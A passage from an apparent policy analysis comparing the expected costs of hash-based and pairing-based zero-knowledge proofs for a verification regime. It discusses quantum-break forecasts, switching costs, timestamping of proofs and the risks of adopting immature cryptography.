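In the example, n × x is $6 million and M is $20 million. If nobody kept a witness or a timestamp, R is zero and L is $30 million, because a break would leave all 15 disputes about original claims unsettled. The right-hand side is then p × $50 million, so hash-based proofs are cheaper whenever p is above 12%. The table gives p and the right-hand side for different forecasts and required lives.

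| Required life of a proof from mid-2028 | Early view | Survey | Late view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20%, $10 million | 8%, $4 million | 2%, $1 million |
| 15 years | 88%, $44 million | 69%, $34 million | 30%, $15 million |
| 30 years | 90%, $45 million | 89%, $44 million | 62%, $31 million |

For claims that must hold for 15 years or more, hash-based proofs are cheaper on every forecast. Even on the late view, the expected cost of pairing-based proofs is more than twice the $6 million that the regime would spend on hash-based ones. For claims that matter for only a year, pairing-based proofs are cheaper except on the early view.

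The condition is too kind to pairing-based proofs in one respect. A regime that has set an end date will pay for the switch whether or not a break ever comes, so M belongs outside the brackets:

n × x < M + p × (R + L).

With this version, $20 million of switching costs outweighs $6 million of extra proving even for claims that last a year.

Timestamps and retained records make R and L small, so M is the main remaining reason to start with hash-based proofs. In the example, starting with them is then worthwhile if each proof costs less than about $67,000 extra ($20 million divided by 300). That seems likely for a minimal proof of a logged total. With software such as SP1, leaving out the pairing-based wrapper saves computation, and the extra cost comes mainly from making the inner proof zero-knowledge and fully hash-based.

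The earlier estimate for proving every training step, however, was $12.5 billion per run. At that price, a hash-based system that took 1% more computation would add $125 million to each proof, more than six times the cost of the whole switch. If proofs are ever made on this scale, pairing-based ones with timestamps could well be the better choice, though nobody has measured whether a hash-based version would need more or less computation.

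### The case for waiting

Better quantum-safe systems may arrive within a few years, and a regime that commits early could choose badly. Żarski and colleagues report that the signature scheme HAWK survived two rounds of NIST's evaluation, but its designers withdrew it in July 2026 after researchers published an attack that recovers its keys much more easily than expected. The Ethereum Foundation warns that rushing to use immature cryptography can add more risk than it removes.

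Waiting is most attractive if the regime would have to replace its first hash-based system anyway, because starting with hash-based proofs would then not save it the cost of a switch. In the example with timestamps and retained records, starting with hash-based proofs is still cheaper as long as the chance of a second switch of the same size is below about 70%.

It is probably well below that. HAWK relied on lattice problems that cryptographers had studied much less than hash functions. A regime that commits to records with SHA-256 already depends on that hash function, so a proof system that also uses it adds fewer new assumptions. If the proof system's low-degree test turns out weaker than expected, adding queries is often enough. Pairing-based cryptography hasn't been stable either. In 2016, a better attack for ordinary computers cut the estimated security of BN254 from about 128 bits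 to about 100, and Zcash moved to BLS12-381. The Block reports that the Ethereum Foundation is concerned that AI models are starting to improve on decades-old algorithms, which could lead to more unexpected attacks on both old and new systems.

A regime can still safely delay switching proof systems if it timestamps every proof and has developers hash their records from the first day. It can then adopt the best system available in 2030 and use it to prove any claim from 2027 whose records survive. Without these precautions, no proof system invented later can show that an undated Groth16 proof existed before quantum computers could forge it.
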